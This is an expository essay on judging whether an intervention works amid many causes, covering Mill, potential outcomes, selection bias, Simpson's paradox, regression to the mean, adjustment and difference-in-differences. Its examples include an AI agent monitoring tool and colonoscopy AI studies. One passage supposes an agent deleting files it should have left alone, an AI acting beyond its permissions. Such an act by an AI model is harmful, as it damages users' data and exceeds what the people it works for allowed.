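# Judging whether an intervention works when many other causes affect the outcome: observational comparison and controlled experiment

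## One intervention among many causes

Causal inference is the study of how to tell from evidence what causes what. Much of it concerns whether a deliberate action, such as giving a drug, changing a law or adding a filter to a piece of software, affected a result that many other things also influence. The action is the *intervention*. The result by which people judge it is the *outcome*, such as recovery from an illness or whether an accident happened. The other factors that help produce or prevent the outcome are the *concurring causes*. In an *observational comparison*, an investigator compares cases that got the intervention with cases that did not, where someone else or circumstance determined which cases got it. In an experiment, the investigator controls which cases get it, and in a *randomised experiment* they are chosen by chance.

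The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of the problem in *A System of Logic* (1843), a treatise on scientific reasoning. He asked whether mercury is a remedy for a given disease (Book III, chapter 10), and left the disease unnamed because the argument does not depend on which disease it is. Patients recover for many reasons, and mercury is at most one of them. Mill chose this example because no method had yet had much success with it.

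### Two difficulties

Mill called the simpler difficulty *plurality of causes*, meaning that the same effect can arise in different ways. Heat, for example, can come from the sun, friction, electricity or a chemical reaction. This undermines what Mill called the Method of Agreement, which looks for the one circumstance that all instances of an effect share. Suppose two patients recover, and the only thing they had in common is that both took mercury. The mercury may still have had no effect on either patient, since rest may have cured one and a strong constitution the other.

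More cases help only if they differ from one another. If twenty patients who have nothing in common except taking mercury all recover, either the mercury cured them or each happened to recover from a different cause. If the twenty are the same age, on the same ward and on the same diet, the other nineteen add almost nothing to the evidence from the first, because the diet could explain the recoveries as well as the mercury could. Mill thought most people make the mistake of relying on the number of cases alone.

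Mill's Method of Difference works even when an effect can have different causes in different cases. It compares two instances that are alike in every circumstance but one. If the effect appears where that circumstance is present and not where it is absent, the circumstance was at least part of the cause in that instance, whatever may cause the effect elsewhere. Two such instances are enough, but they are hard to find.

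The harder difficulty is *intermixture of effects*, in which several causes act on the same outcome at once and their contributions add up or cancel in a single total. Mill, in *Of the Composition of Causes*, an earlier chapter of the same book, gives the example of a reservoir that a stream fills and a drain empties. If the two balance, the water level stays constant. Someone watching only the level would conclude that neither stream nor drain does anything, even though each moves as much water as it would alone.

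Mill contrasted this with chemical combination, in which hydrogen and oxygen lose their own properties and form water. He thought the chemical case was easier to study, because a new substance is easy to notice, whereas a sum of effects doesn't show which cause produced which part.

From cases like the reservoir he drew the idea that a cause has a *tendency*, which it keeps even when something counteracts it. An upward pull of one ton won't lift a three-ton block, but a scale under the block will read one ton less. The law "this force moves bodies" is therefore false unless it is reworded as "this force tends to move bodies", which is true without exception. In the same way, mercury might tend to cure a disease and still fail in a particular patient because other influences were too strong.

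This is right, but it also lets anyone defend a useless drug by claiming that it tends to cure and that something always gets in the way. We can check the claim about the block because the scale detects the pull even when nothing moves. Mill had no such instrument for mercury, and he spends most of his chapter arguing that there could not be one.

### Three methods and Mill's verdicts

He considered three ways to find out. In *deduction*, an investigator works out what the drug should do from known properties of mercury and known laws of the body. In *simple observation*, the investigator starts from recoveries and failures as they occur and looks back at who had taken mercury. In *experiment*, the investigator gives mercury to patients in as many different circumstances as possible and observes what follows.

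Mill argued that simple observation reveals almost nothing about whether a treatment works. If every recovery followed a dose of mercury, one could generalise with some confidence, but plurality of causes means that many patients will recover without it. If doctors give mercury to everybody, the patients who don't recover will all have taken it too. When many causes combine, each usually contributes little, so the outcome will not follow any single cause even roughly. At best, hospital returns would show somewhat more recoveries among patients who took the drug, which Mill considered "a result of very secondary value even as a guide to practice".

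A modern reader may find this odd, since most drugs that work show their effect as "rather more recoveries". Such a figure is hard to trust when it comes from hospital records, because the patients who got mercury may have differed from the rest before treatment. Mill's complaint in this passage is mainly that the share is small, but he also doubted observation more generally. In his chapter on observation and experiment, he argued that observation without experiment "cannot prove causation" unless it is supported by deduction. For example, night always follows day, but neither causes the other.

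So one would expect him to recommend experiment. In that earlier chapter he praised it warmly: an experimenter can produce a cause at will, in known surroundings, and see what changes. For mercury he decided that anything like a scientific experiment is "out of the question". His reasons go step by step:

- An experimenter should introduce the agent into circumstances that are exactly known. Nobody knows all the circumstances of a living patient. Mill allowed that repeating the trial in varied conditions would ease this, since no one unknown cause is then likely to be present every time.
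- The experimenter should also keep out every other cause that acts on the same outcome, or else know its contribution and subtract it. With recovery neither is possible. To subtract the share of rest, diet and constitution one would need to know those shares already, which is the same problem again.
- Comparing a patient before and after the dose fails, because the other causes went on working in the meantime.
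- Comparing a treated patient with an untreated one fails too. Two patients alike in everything but the mercury have probably never existed, and if they did, no one could know it.

Mill made an exception for very strong remedies. Quinine, colchicum, lime juice and cod-liver oil do not always succeed, but they succeed so often, and against such resistance, that direct trial had shown they work. This exception covers few of the cases people argue about, because there is seldom much dispute when an effect is large enough to outweigh all the other causes, and Mill expected most causes to contribute only a small share of the outcome.

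That left deduction, which Mill recommended for politics and history as well as for medicine. But deduction needs premises, and in his own example the known laws of the body had so far explained little. Anyone who accepts his whole argument therefore has no dependable way to learn whether a moderately useful drug works. His objection to experiment is the serious part, because he is right that no two patients match and that nobody can list, let alone measure, everything that affects recovery. Any defence of experiment has to hold without matching patients or a complete list of causes.

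### Two potential outcomes, one of them visible

Statisticians now express Mill's question in notation that makes the obstacle precise. Each patient has two possible outcomes, Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it. Each equals 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. The drug's effect on that patient is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). According to *Causal Inference* (2025), a comparison of rival frameworks, Jerzy Neyman introduced this notation for randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended it to observational studies in 1974.

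A patient either takes the drug or does not, so only one of the two possible outcomes happens. The other is the *counterfactual*, what would have happened to the same case had the intervention been different. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same case, so the intervention's effect on that case cannot be observed either. Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference."

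This table gives both outcomes for each of six invented patients, though no real observer could know both. The last two columns show the information a doctor would have.

| Patient | Y(1), with the drug | Y(0), without it | Effect | Took the drug? | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no | recovery |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | +1 | yes | recovery |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | +1 | no | no recovery |
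| 4 | 1 | 0 | +1 | no | no recovery |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | no recovery |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | −1 | yes | no recovery |
| Average | 4/6 | 2/6 | +2/6 | | |

If all six patients took the drug, four would recover. If none did, two would. The drug therefore raises the recovery rate from one third to two thirds, although patient 1 would recover without it, patient 5 would not recover even with it, and patient 6 would be harmed by it. A sceptic could correctly cite all three cases, but the drug would still be worth having.

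The figure in the bottom row is the *average effect*, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the mean over a stated group of cases. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) follows Rubin in calling the full set of paired outcomes the "Science Table", and notes that only half of it can ever be observed. In the invented example, the observed half is also misleading. One in three treated patients and one in three untreated patients recover, which makes the drug look useless.

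What makes the average worth defining is a small piece of algebra. The mean of the differences equals the difference of the means:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The left side involves pairs of outcomes that no one can observe together. The right side has two separate averages, which can be estimated from different patients. Patients who took the drug give information about E[Y(1)], and untreated patients give information about E[Y(0)]. Holland called this the statistical solution. It replaces the unobservable effect on one patient with an average effect over many, which can be estimated. He added that whether this works depends on how patients come to be in each group. The best-known way to make it work is to assign them at random.

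Holland contrasted the statistical solution with what he called the scientific solution, which assumes that two units are interchangeable, or that one unit will behave tomorrow as it did today. When someone flicks a switch and the light comes on, no control group is needed, because rooms do not usually light up by themselves at that moment. Mill had this kind of experiment in mind. His argument shows that patients do not satisfy its assumption, but not that the average effect across patients is impossible to estimate. Holland thought Mill never took variation between units seriously. That seems a little unfair, since much of Mill's chapter concerns patients who recover or fail to recover for different reasons, but he does treat this variation mainly as an obstacle, whereas the modern approach averages over it.

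The average effect applies to a particular group, and if the effect varies a lot from case to case, the average may not describe any individual well. The effect is also always relative to an alternative. "Without the drug" might mean no treatment, another drug, or bed rest, and the drug's effect can differ for each.

### Three questions that sound alike

People say "the drug works" and may mean any of three things.

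They may mean that it contributes on average. In the table it does, by a third.

People who say a treatment worked may mean that it caused one particular recovery. That is a different question from whether it raises the recovery rate, and even a perfect experiment may not answer it. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) uses the example of Ann, who had a headache, took aspirin and got better. Suppose a very large randomised trial on people like her found that 30% recover with aspirin and 12% without. If Ann is still deciding whether to take aspirin, those two numbers are all she needs. If she has already recovered and wants to know whether the aspirin did it, they give only a range. Of every 100 such people, 30 would recover with aspirin. At most 12 of those would have recovered anyway, so at least 18 of the 30, or 60%, recovered because of the drug. But the 12 who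 would recover without aspirin could all be people whose headaches would persist if they took it, in which case all 30 recovered because of the drug. The probability that aspirin cured Ann is therefore between 60% and 100%, and a larger trial of the same kind would not narrow that range.

The six patients show why. A trial estimates the column averages, 4/6 and 2/6. In the table, three of the four who would recover with the drug owe their recovery to it. If the six were instead two who recover either way, two whom the drug cures and two who stay ill regardless, the column averages would be the same, but only two of the four would owe their recovery to the drug. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) states that even the best possible evidence about a treatment's effects is usually not enough to determine the probability that it caused a given outcome. Evidence that each link between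 treatment and outcome held in a particular case can raise confidence that the treatment was the cause.

Courts regularly face this distinction. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, describe a suit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Lipitor, Pfizer's cholesterol drug, had given them diabetes. The women had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had done so in their individual cases. The court found the general claim unproven for the three lower doses but open to consideration at 80 mg, and the individual claim unproven in the two test cases. Dawid and Musio go further than most statisticians and argue that only the individual question requires counterfactuals, because a decision about what to do next can rest on two forecasts, one for each option. Estimating an average effect requires the same comparison with or without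 counterfactuals, so this disagreement matters little here.

The remaining meaning is that the drug is *necessary* (nobody recovers without it) or *sufficient* (everybody who takes it recovers). The drug in the table is neither. Hardly any intervention against a complicated problem is either, and being neither is no evidence against an average benefit. People are similarly loose when they look for "the" cause of an outcome. Dawid and colleagues imagine Ted, who smoked for twenty years, lived beside a polluted road and developed lung cancer. Smoking and pollution can each be *a* cause, and their probabilities of having contributed may sum to more than one.

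Average contribution is the subject from here on. It is what someone needs to know before deciding whether to use an intervention again.

### The same question about AI systems

Developers of artificial intelligence also face this problem, which can be described using four terms. A *model* is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as the language model behind a chatbot. An *agent* is a model that uses software tools to act in several steps, for instance to edit files or send messages. A *safeguard* is a measure meant to reduce harm from a model or agent, such as a filter, a review step or a training method. An *evaluation* is a test that scores a model on a fixed set of tasks.

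If an agent deletes files it should have left alone, it may have misread the request, or somebody may have given it wider permissions than the job required. These possibilities illustrate plurality of causes. If a company adds a safeguard in the same month that its customers start handing the agent riskier work, the number of incidents may stay level, like the water in Mill's reservoir, because the safeguard prevents as many as the riskier work adds. To decide whether to keep the safeguard, the company needs to know how many incidents there would have been without it. Asking whether the safeguard failed in a particular incident is natural, but it doesn't answer that question.

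## Why comparing treated and untreated cases misleads

A company that wants to know what effect its safeguard has will usually start with its own records and compare the incident rate where the safeguard was on with the rate where it was off. An invented example shows how misleading this comparison can be, because the safeguard's true effect is known from the start.

The company runs 100,000 agent sessions in a month. In 20,000 high-risk sessions, the agent can do serious damage, for instance by changing a live database. Without monitoring, 5% of these sessions and 0.2% of the 80,000 low-risk ones would end in an incident. A monitoring tool halves both rates. It costs money to run, so staff switch it on for 90% of the high-risk sessions and 10% of the low-risk ones.

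| Sessions | Monitored | Incidents | Rate | Unmonitored | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 18,000 | 450 | 2.5% | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| Low-risk | 8,000 | 8 | 0.1% | 72,000 | 144 | 0.2% |
| All | 26,000 | 458 | 1.76% | 74,000 | 244 | 0.33% |

In the bottom row, monitored sessions go wrong five times as often as unmonitored ones. Someone who saw only that row could easily and wrongly blame the tool, perhaps supposing that staff grow careless when they know it is running. If the company switched the tool off for that reason, it would have 458 more incidents a month.

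### The observed difference has two parts

The notation of potential outcomes shows where the error comes from. Call the cases that got the intervention "treated", and read the upright bar as "among". The records give the outcome with the intervention among treated cases and the outcome without it among untreated ones:

observed difference = E[Y(1) | treated] − E[Y(0) | untreated]

Now subtract and add the same quantity, E[Y(0) | treated], which is the average outcome the treated cases would have had without the intervention:

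observed difference = (E[Y(1) | treated] − E[Y(0) | treated]) + (E[Y(0) | treated] − E[Y(0) | untreated])

The first bracket is the effect on the treated. The second is the *selection bias*, the difference in outcomes that would exist even if the intervention did nothing, because the two groups differ in other ways. This split follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any comparison of treated and untreated groups.

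In the example, the 26,000 monitored sessions would have produced 900 high-risk and 16 low-risk incidents without the tool. That is 916 in all, or 3.52%. In percentage points:

- effect on the treated: 1.76 − 3.52 = −1.76
- selection bias: 3.52 − 0.33 = +3.19
- observed difference: −1.76 + 3.19 = +1.43

The company cannot observe the 3.52% because it is a counterfactual. Its records contain 1.76% and 0.33%, which are consistent with either a helpful or a harmful tool. A tool that did nothing would have looked nearly eleven times as bad as no monitoring, and even one that prevented nine in ten incidents would have looked slightly worse.

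Even without selection bias, the comparison would give only the effect on the treated, which may differ from the average effect over all cases. Monitoring every session would lower the overall rate from 1.16% to 0.58%. This average effect of −0.58 points is much smaller than the −1.76 points for the monitored sessions, because most sessions have little risk to remove. The two effects also differ for the six patients in the earlier table, although there is no selection bias there, since one in three patients in each group would have recovered without the drug. Among the three who took the drug, it helped one, harmed one and left one unchanged, while two of the three who did not take it would have benefited.

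### When the worst-off get the treatment

Patients in intensive care die more often than patients on general wards because doctors send patients there who are already in danger. Concluding from the death rates that intensive care kills people would be an error that epidemiologists call *confounding by indication*, since an *indication* is a medical reason to give a treatment. The severity of the illness is a *confounder*, a factor that affects both who gets the intervention and the outcome.

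The mistake is obvious with intensive care because everyone knows that patients go there when they are very ill. It is much harder to spot when doctors give a drug slightly more often to patients who look slightly worse, especially if the doctors don't record what they noticed.

The more sensibly people target the intervention at risky cases, the more misleading the comparison becomes. If the company had monitored 26% of both high-risk and low-risk sessions, the recorded rates would have been 0.58% with monitoring and 1.16% without, which is the right answer. If it had monitored every high-risk session and no others, the rates would have been 2.5% with monitoring and 0.2% without.

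The bias can also make a treatment look better than it is. Surgeons often decline to operate on patients who are too frail to survive the operation, so those who have surgery start out healthier than those who don't. A useless operation could therefore appear to save lives.

### When the total contradicts every subgroup

In the monitoring table, the tool does better in both the high-risk and low-risk rows but worse in the total. Statisticians call such a reversal *Simpson's paradox*. This happens because each total is a weighted average of the rates above it, and the weights differ. High-risk sessions make up 69% of monitored sessions and 3% of unmonitored ones.

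The reversal can happen even when nobody chooses who gets treated. In a hypothetical hospital, 1% of planned operations and 10% of emergency operations end in death. Emergencies make up a tenth of operations, so the overall death rate is 1.9%. The next year the surgeons improve, and the two rates fall to 0.8% and 8%. But a neighbouring hospital has closed its emergency department, so emergencies now make up half of operations and the overall death rate rises to 4.4%.

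Here the subgroups give the better answer, because the type of operation was settled before the surgeons did anything. But subgroups can also mislead. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, splitting patients by their blood pressure after treatment can hide the drug's benefit.

A reversal is at least a warning, but a company can see it only if it recorded which sessions were risky. Otherwise it would have only the bottom row of its table, where nothing would look odd.

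### Before and after

Comparing the same hospital or company before and after an intervention can also mislead, even though each resembles its earlier self more than it resembles another hospital or company. The decomposition still applies, with the earlier cases as the untreated ones and the selection bias as any change in the outcome that would have happened anyway.

Part of that change can be chance. If 100 road junctions are equally dangerous and average two accidents a year each, about five of them will have five or more accidents in any one year through bad luck. Suppose the council puts cameras at those five. The next year they average two accidents each, a fall of over 60% that would have happened without the cameras. An extreme measurement is usually partly luck, so the next one tends to be more ordinary. This is called *regression to the mean*. It matters most when a bad reading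 is the reason for acting, as it usually is. A company that adds a safeguard after its worst month should expect a better month next, even if the safeguard does nothing.

Other changes can also coincide with the intervention. *Association of an integrated management strategy with operating room efficiency*, a before-and-after study in a hospital, evaluated a package of redesigned workflows, new coordinating roles, new software, training, dashboards and drills. All of these started at once, and the study acknowledges that its data cannot isolate the effect of any single part. The hospital had only six monthly figures from before the change and six from after, too few to tell whether efficiency was already improving.

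### Endoscopists before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Some clinics now use AI tools that mark suspicious spots on the screen. The researchers asked whether doctors who work with such a tool find adenomas less often when it is off.

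Four Polish centres introduced the AI tool between 25 November and 14 December 2021, as part of a trial in which the date determined whether it was on or off. The researchers' main comparison covered only examinations done without AI, in roughly the three months before the introduction and the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

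They found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the usual allowance for chance) of 1.6 to 10.5 points. After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 30% lower. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

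So the rate probably fell by more than chance would explain. It is harder to say whether AI caused the fall, because the study had no group of endoscopists who worked through the same months without the tool.

On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. This freed capacity for the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more growths. That is possible, but the total workload may have grown by much less, because the count covers only diagnostic examinations and screening had stopped. A change in which patients were examined seems a more serious worry. Budzyń and colleagues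 list the suspension as a possible confounder.

They also argued that their result was more striking because the later group had more men and more sedation, both of which would normally raise detection. This argument is only partly convincing, because in their own data sedation made no detectable difference, while age mattered most, and the later patients were slightly younger (a median of 59 against 62). The adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from the rest. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) thought that some confounding probably remained after the adjustment. She also pointed out that the study lacked withdrawal times, which measure how long the doctor inspects the bowel while withdrawing the scope and can strongly affect how much the doctor finds.

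In the later period, the detection rate was 25.3% for examinations with AI and 22.4% for those without, compared with 28.4% in the earlier period. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that randomised trials may therefore exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison group have got worse. But the three rates would be the same if the later patients had fewer adenomas, so they don't show whether the doctors got worse.

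Osmani also doubted that someone with over 27 years of experience could lose real skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues had defended their study with a similar point, arguing that experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to drift over so short a period, so the passage of time shouldn't explain the fall. But that argument also counts against lost skill. A change in attention could still explain the fall, and is closer to what they suspected, since they wrote of doctors becoming less focused without AI.

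The researchers said regression to the mean could also explain why the centres with the highest starting rates fell furthest, one of them by 12.1 points from 39.7%. It hardly explains why all four centres fell, since nobody had picked them for having unusually high rates that autumn. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raised another explanation, seasonal variation, which a comparison of two three-month periods cannot rule out.

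The journal printed letters about the study in December 2025. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted that the detection rate fell and argued that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job when a tool reliably does one part. Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori replied that the study "was designed to generate hypotheses rather than to provide definitive conclusions", and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is genuine, with attention to control conditions and effects of time. They did not discuss workload. Their reply is more cautious than the original paper, whose discussion opens by stating that exposure to AI reduced the detection rate.

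Mori also worked on a later Norwegian study that found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers measured how often an examination found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before they had the tool and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that chance could easily explain.

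This doesn't refute the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and a lapse of attention might wear off once the tool is gone. The Norwegian comparison is also before-and-after, and it covers a longer period in which doctors could have improved or declined for other reasons.

The combined rate for the seven less experienced Norwegian doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, although only two of the seven had clearly improved. The mix of doctors had shifted, with the three who had the lowest initial rates doing 44% of the group's examinations in the first phase but only 12% in the last. The rise almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination.

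### Looking only at failures, or only at reports

People tend to study the cases that went wrong. Suppose 90% of drivers wear a seat belt, belted and unbelted drivers crash equally often, and a belt halves the risk of dying in a crash. Then 82% of the drivers who die will have been wearing one. Someone who reads only the files on fatal crashes will mostly see drivers who died despite wearing a belt, and may wrongly conclude that belts don't help.

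This is *selection on the outcome*, which means that whether a case enters the study depends on how it turned out. In the monitoring example, 458 of the 702 incidents, or 65%, happened in monitored sessions. A review of incidents alone could report that figure accurately but couldn't show whether the tool helps, because it would include only cases where the safeguards failed. The review also needs sessions that went well. Epidemiologists often begin with people who have a disease, then find people without it and compare how many in each group had the suspected exposure.

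Reporting causes a related problem, since unreported incidents never enter the records. Suppose a hospital has 200 medication errors a year and staff report 20% of them, so the official count is 40. After the hospital introduces a new checking procedure, errors fall to 150, but staff now notice and report 60% of them, so the official count rises to 90. Monitoring tools are especially prone to this problem because they are designed to detect incidents. If the company learned of every incident in monitored sessions but only half of those in unmonitored ones, the recorded rate without monitoring would drop from 0.33% to 0.16%, and the tool would look even worse.

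### Why more data of the same kind does not help

An estimate can miss the truth through random error, which differs from sample to sample, or through bias, which pushes every sample the same way. Statisticians combine the two in one formula for the average squared distance between an estimate and the true value:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

Adding cases reduces the variance, which is inversely proportional to the number of cases, but does not change the bias as long as the new cases reach the records in the same way as the old ones. The next table shows the naive comparison for the monitoring tool at different sample sizes, assuming that each sample shows exactly the rates in the example. The true effect on monitored sessions is −1.76 points at every sample size.

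| Sessions | Observed difference | 95% confidence interval (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +1.43 | −0.2 to +3.1 |
| 100,000 | +1.43 | +1.27 to +1.60 |
| 10,000,000 | +1.43 | +1.42 to +1.45 |

With 1,000 sessions, a careful analyst would reasonably conclude nothing. With ten million, the analyst would be almost certain, correctly, that monitoring is associated with more incidents, but might easily take that as proof that monitoring causes them.

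The interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points in the Polish study likewise accounts only for chance. Thousands more examinations from the same centres in the same months would have narrowed it without showing whether the AI tool or the suspended screening programme caused the difference. Figures from Polish centres that lost their screening patients that winter but had no AI tool would have been far more useful.

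## Correcting an observational comparison

Knowing more about each case can reduce selection bias, but collecting more records does not. If the company recorded which sessions were high-risk, it can compare monitored and unmonitored sessions within each risk group, then combine the two results. Statisticians call this *adjusting* (or controlling) for risk.

### Standardisation

The usual way to combine the results is *standardisation*:

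average effect = Σₓ P(x) × (E[Y | treated, x] − E[Y | untreated, x])

Here x is a group of cases that are alike on the measured factors, P(x) is that group's share of all cases, and Σ means the sum over all groups. Both averages use the same weights, unlike the company's totals.

High-risk sessions are 20% of the total, so the adjusted rates are:

- monitored: 0.2 × 2.5% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.58%
- unmonitored: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 1.16%

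These are the true rates with every session monitored and with none.

*Inverse probability weighting* gives the same answer. Only one high-risk session in ten went unmonitored, so each of those 2,000 sessions counts as ten, and their 100 incidents count as 1,000. Nine in ten low-risk sessions went unmonitored, so their 144 incidents count as 160. The total is 1,160 incidents in 100,000 sessions, or 1.16%. This estimate depends heavily on the small group of unmonitored high-risk sessions. If chance had produced 80 incidents there instead of 100, the estimate would have fallen to 0.96%.

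The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins, in their textbook *Causal Inference*, give the conditions under which such a figure is an average effect:

- *Exchangeability*: within each group, who gets the intervention is unrelated to the potential outcomes. Staff must not have picked out the most dangerous of the high-risk sessions for monitoring.
- *Positivity*: every group contains both treated and untreated cases. If staff had monitored all the high-risk sessions, the records would contain nothing about how such sessions go without the tool.
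- *Consistency*: the intervention is well defined and matches what happened in the data. If "monitored" meant a live reviewer in some sessions and an unread log file in others, it would be unclear what the average described.

Hernán and Robins call these conditions "often heroic". An analyst can check positivity by counting cases, but can't check exchangeability because it depends on counterfactuals. In their example, surgeons give heart transplants more often to patients in critical condition and to nonsmokers, but the investigators record only how ill the patients are. Among equally ill patients, those who received transplants would then have tended to live longer even without them. Recording smoking would fix that problem, but there might be others that nobody had thought of.

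### When the risk label is often wrong

The company may know what the confounder is but measure it badly. Suppose the recorded risk label is right for 80% of sessions, and the errors are unrelated to monitoring and to incidents. Then 14,400 of the 18,000 monitored high-risk sessions get the label "high", and so do 1,600 of the 8,000 monitored low-risk sessions. The same calculation for the other groups gives this table, with the expected number of incidents in each.

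| Recorded label | Monitored | Incidents | Rate | Unmonitored | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16,000 | 361.6 | 2.26% | 16,000 | 108.8 | 0.68% |
| Low | 10,000 | 96.4 | 0.96% | 58,000 | 135.2 | 0.23% |

The label is "high" for 32% of all sessions, so standardisation gives:

- monitored: 0.32 × 2.26% + 0.68 × 0.96% ≈ 1.38%
- unmonitored: 0.32 × 0.68% + 0.68 × 0.23% ≈ 0.38%

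Monitoring still looks more than three times worse than no monitoring. The adjustment removed only about a fifth of the gap between the naive comparison and the true effect.

The 80% accurate label fails because there are so many unmonitored low-risk sessions. It wrongly labels 14,400 of these 72,000 sessions "high", but correctly labels only 1,600 unmonitored high-risk sessions. Nine in ten of the unmonitored sessions labelled "high" are therefore low-risk, compared with one in ten of the monitored ones. Even with a 95% accurate label, the tool would look harmful, with a rate of 0.84% for monitored sessions and 0.59% for unmonitored ones. The two rates would be equal only at an accuracy of about 97%.

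Ogburn and VanderWeele (2011), in *On the Nondifferential Misclassification of a Binary Confounder*, proved that adjusting for a poorly recorded two-valued confounder gives an answer between the crude one and the true one, provided that the confounder affects the outcome in the same direction with and without the intervention. High risk meets this condition here, so the adjustment has at least moved the estimate closer to the truth. Epidemiologists had cited the result for decades without a proof, and usually without the condition. The paper also gives a counterexample in which the confounder is harmful in one group and protective in the other, and adjustment makes the estimated risk ratio worse. It cites earlier work showing that a confounder with more than two levels can cause the same problem, so the guarantee would not cover a label with the values "low", "medium" and "high".

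### What to adjust for

It is tempting to adjust for everything in the records. A *causal diagram* shows why that can be a mistake. Each arrow in it runs from a cause to something it affects:

```
   session risk ----------------------+
        |                             |
        v                             v
   monitoring ---> agent paused ---> incident
        |                             |
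        v                             |
   support ticket <-------------------+
```

Session risk is a confounder. It creates a *back-door path*, a connection between monitoring and incidents that isn't caused by monitoring. Adjusting for risk blocks this path.

In this diagram, the tool works by causing the pause, so adjusting for the pause would hide the tool's benefit. Similarly, splitting patients by their blood pressure after treatment can hide the benefit of a stroke drug that works by lowering blood pressure.

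The support ticket is a common effect of monitoring and incidents, because either an alert from the tool or an incident can open one. Suppose the tool has no effect on incidents, which occur in 1% of 10,000 monitored sessions and 1% of 10,000 similar unmonitored ones. Staff open a ticket for each incident, and the tool's false alarms open tickets for another 400 monitored sessions. Among sessions with a ticket, 100 of 500 monitored ones had an incident, compared with 100 of 100 unmonitored ones. An analyst who compared only these sessions would wrongly conclude that the tool prevents 80% of incidents.

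*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to block every non-causal path between intervention and outcome without adjusting for the outcome, any variable on a causal path to it, or anything those variables affect. A common shortcut is to adjust for everything settled before the intervention and nothing after it. This usually works, but *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) lists exceptions. Adjusting for some later variables is harmless, while adjusting for some earlier ones, such as a variable that affects only who gets the intervention, makes the estimate worse.

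Suppose some shift leaders switch the tool on more readily than others, and staff on every shift also switch it on in response to warning signs that nobody records. Comparing sessions only within a shift removes the variation in monitoring that had nothing to do with danger. A larger share of the remaining variation is due to the warning signs, so the bias grows. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) recommends adjusting only for earlier variables that influence the intervention, the outcome or both. That is a better shortcut, but it would still include the shift leader, who influences whether the tool is on.

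The arrows in a diagram are assumptions that may be wrong. If the company has left out the warning signs, the estimate will be wrong and the diagram will not show the error. Some designs therefore rely on knowing how cases came to get the intervention, which may be easier to learn than a full list of confounders.

### Difference-in-differences

Companies often release a feature in one region before another. *Difference-in-differences* uses the later region to estimate how the outcome would have changed anyway:

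effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose a safeguard goes live in Europe, where incidents per thousand sessions fall from 12 to 9. In America, which doesn't have it yet, they rise from 8 to 10. Subtracting America's change from Europe's gives an estimated effect of −3 − 2 = −5. This method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that the two regions would have changed by the same amount without the safeguard, even if they started at different levels. *How Divorce Reforms Induced Married Couples to Supply More Labor* (2026) writes this as E[Yᵢₜ(0)] = αᵢ + βₜ, where the expected outcome without the intervention is a fixed level for each case i plus an amount for each period t that is the same for every case. The method also requires that nobody changes their behaviour in anticipation of the intervention.

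"The same amount" depends on the scale. If we instead assume that Europe would have risen by 25%, as America did, it would have reached 15, and the effect would be −6.

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used this design on Change.org, which released an AI writing tool region by region. The main comparison covered 279,131 petitions, from 65 weeks before the tool and 11 weeks after. The tool changed the petitions, but the study found no effect on their success. Eleven weeks is a fairly short time for a petition to achieve anything, so the null result is less certain than the sample size suggests.

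*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies how AI tools changed the output of a company's software developers. Change.org chose when each region got the tool, but these developers started at different times, some before the company told everyone to. Because adopters and non-adopters already differed, the study looks at how each developer's monthly output changed around adoption instead of comparing the two groups directly. This removes fixed differences in skill, but bias would remain if developers tended to pick up the tools just as a busy project began.

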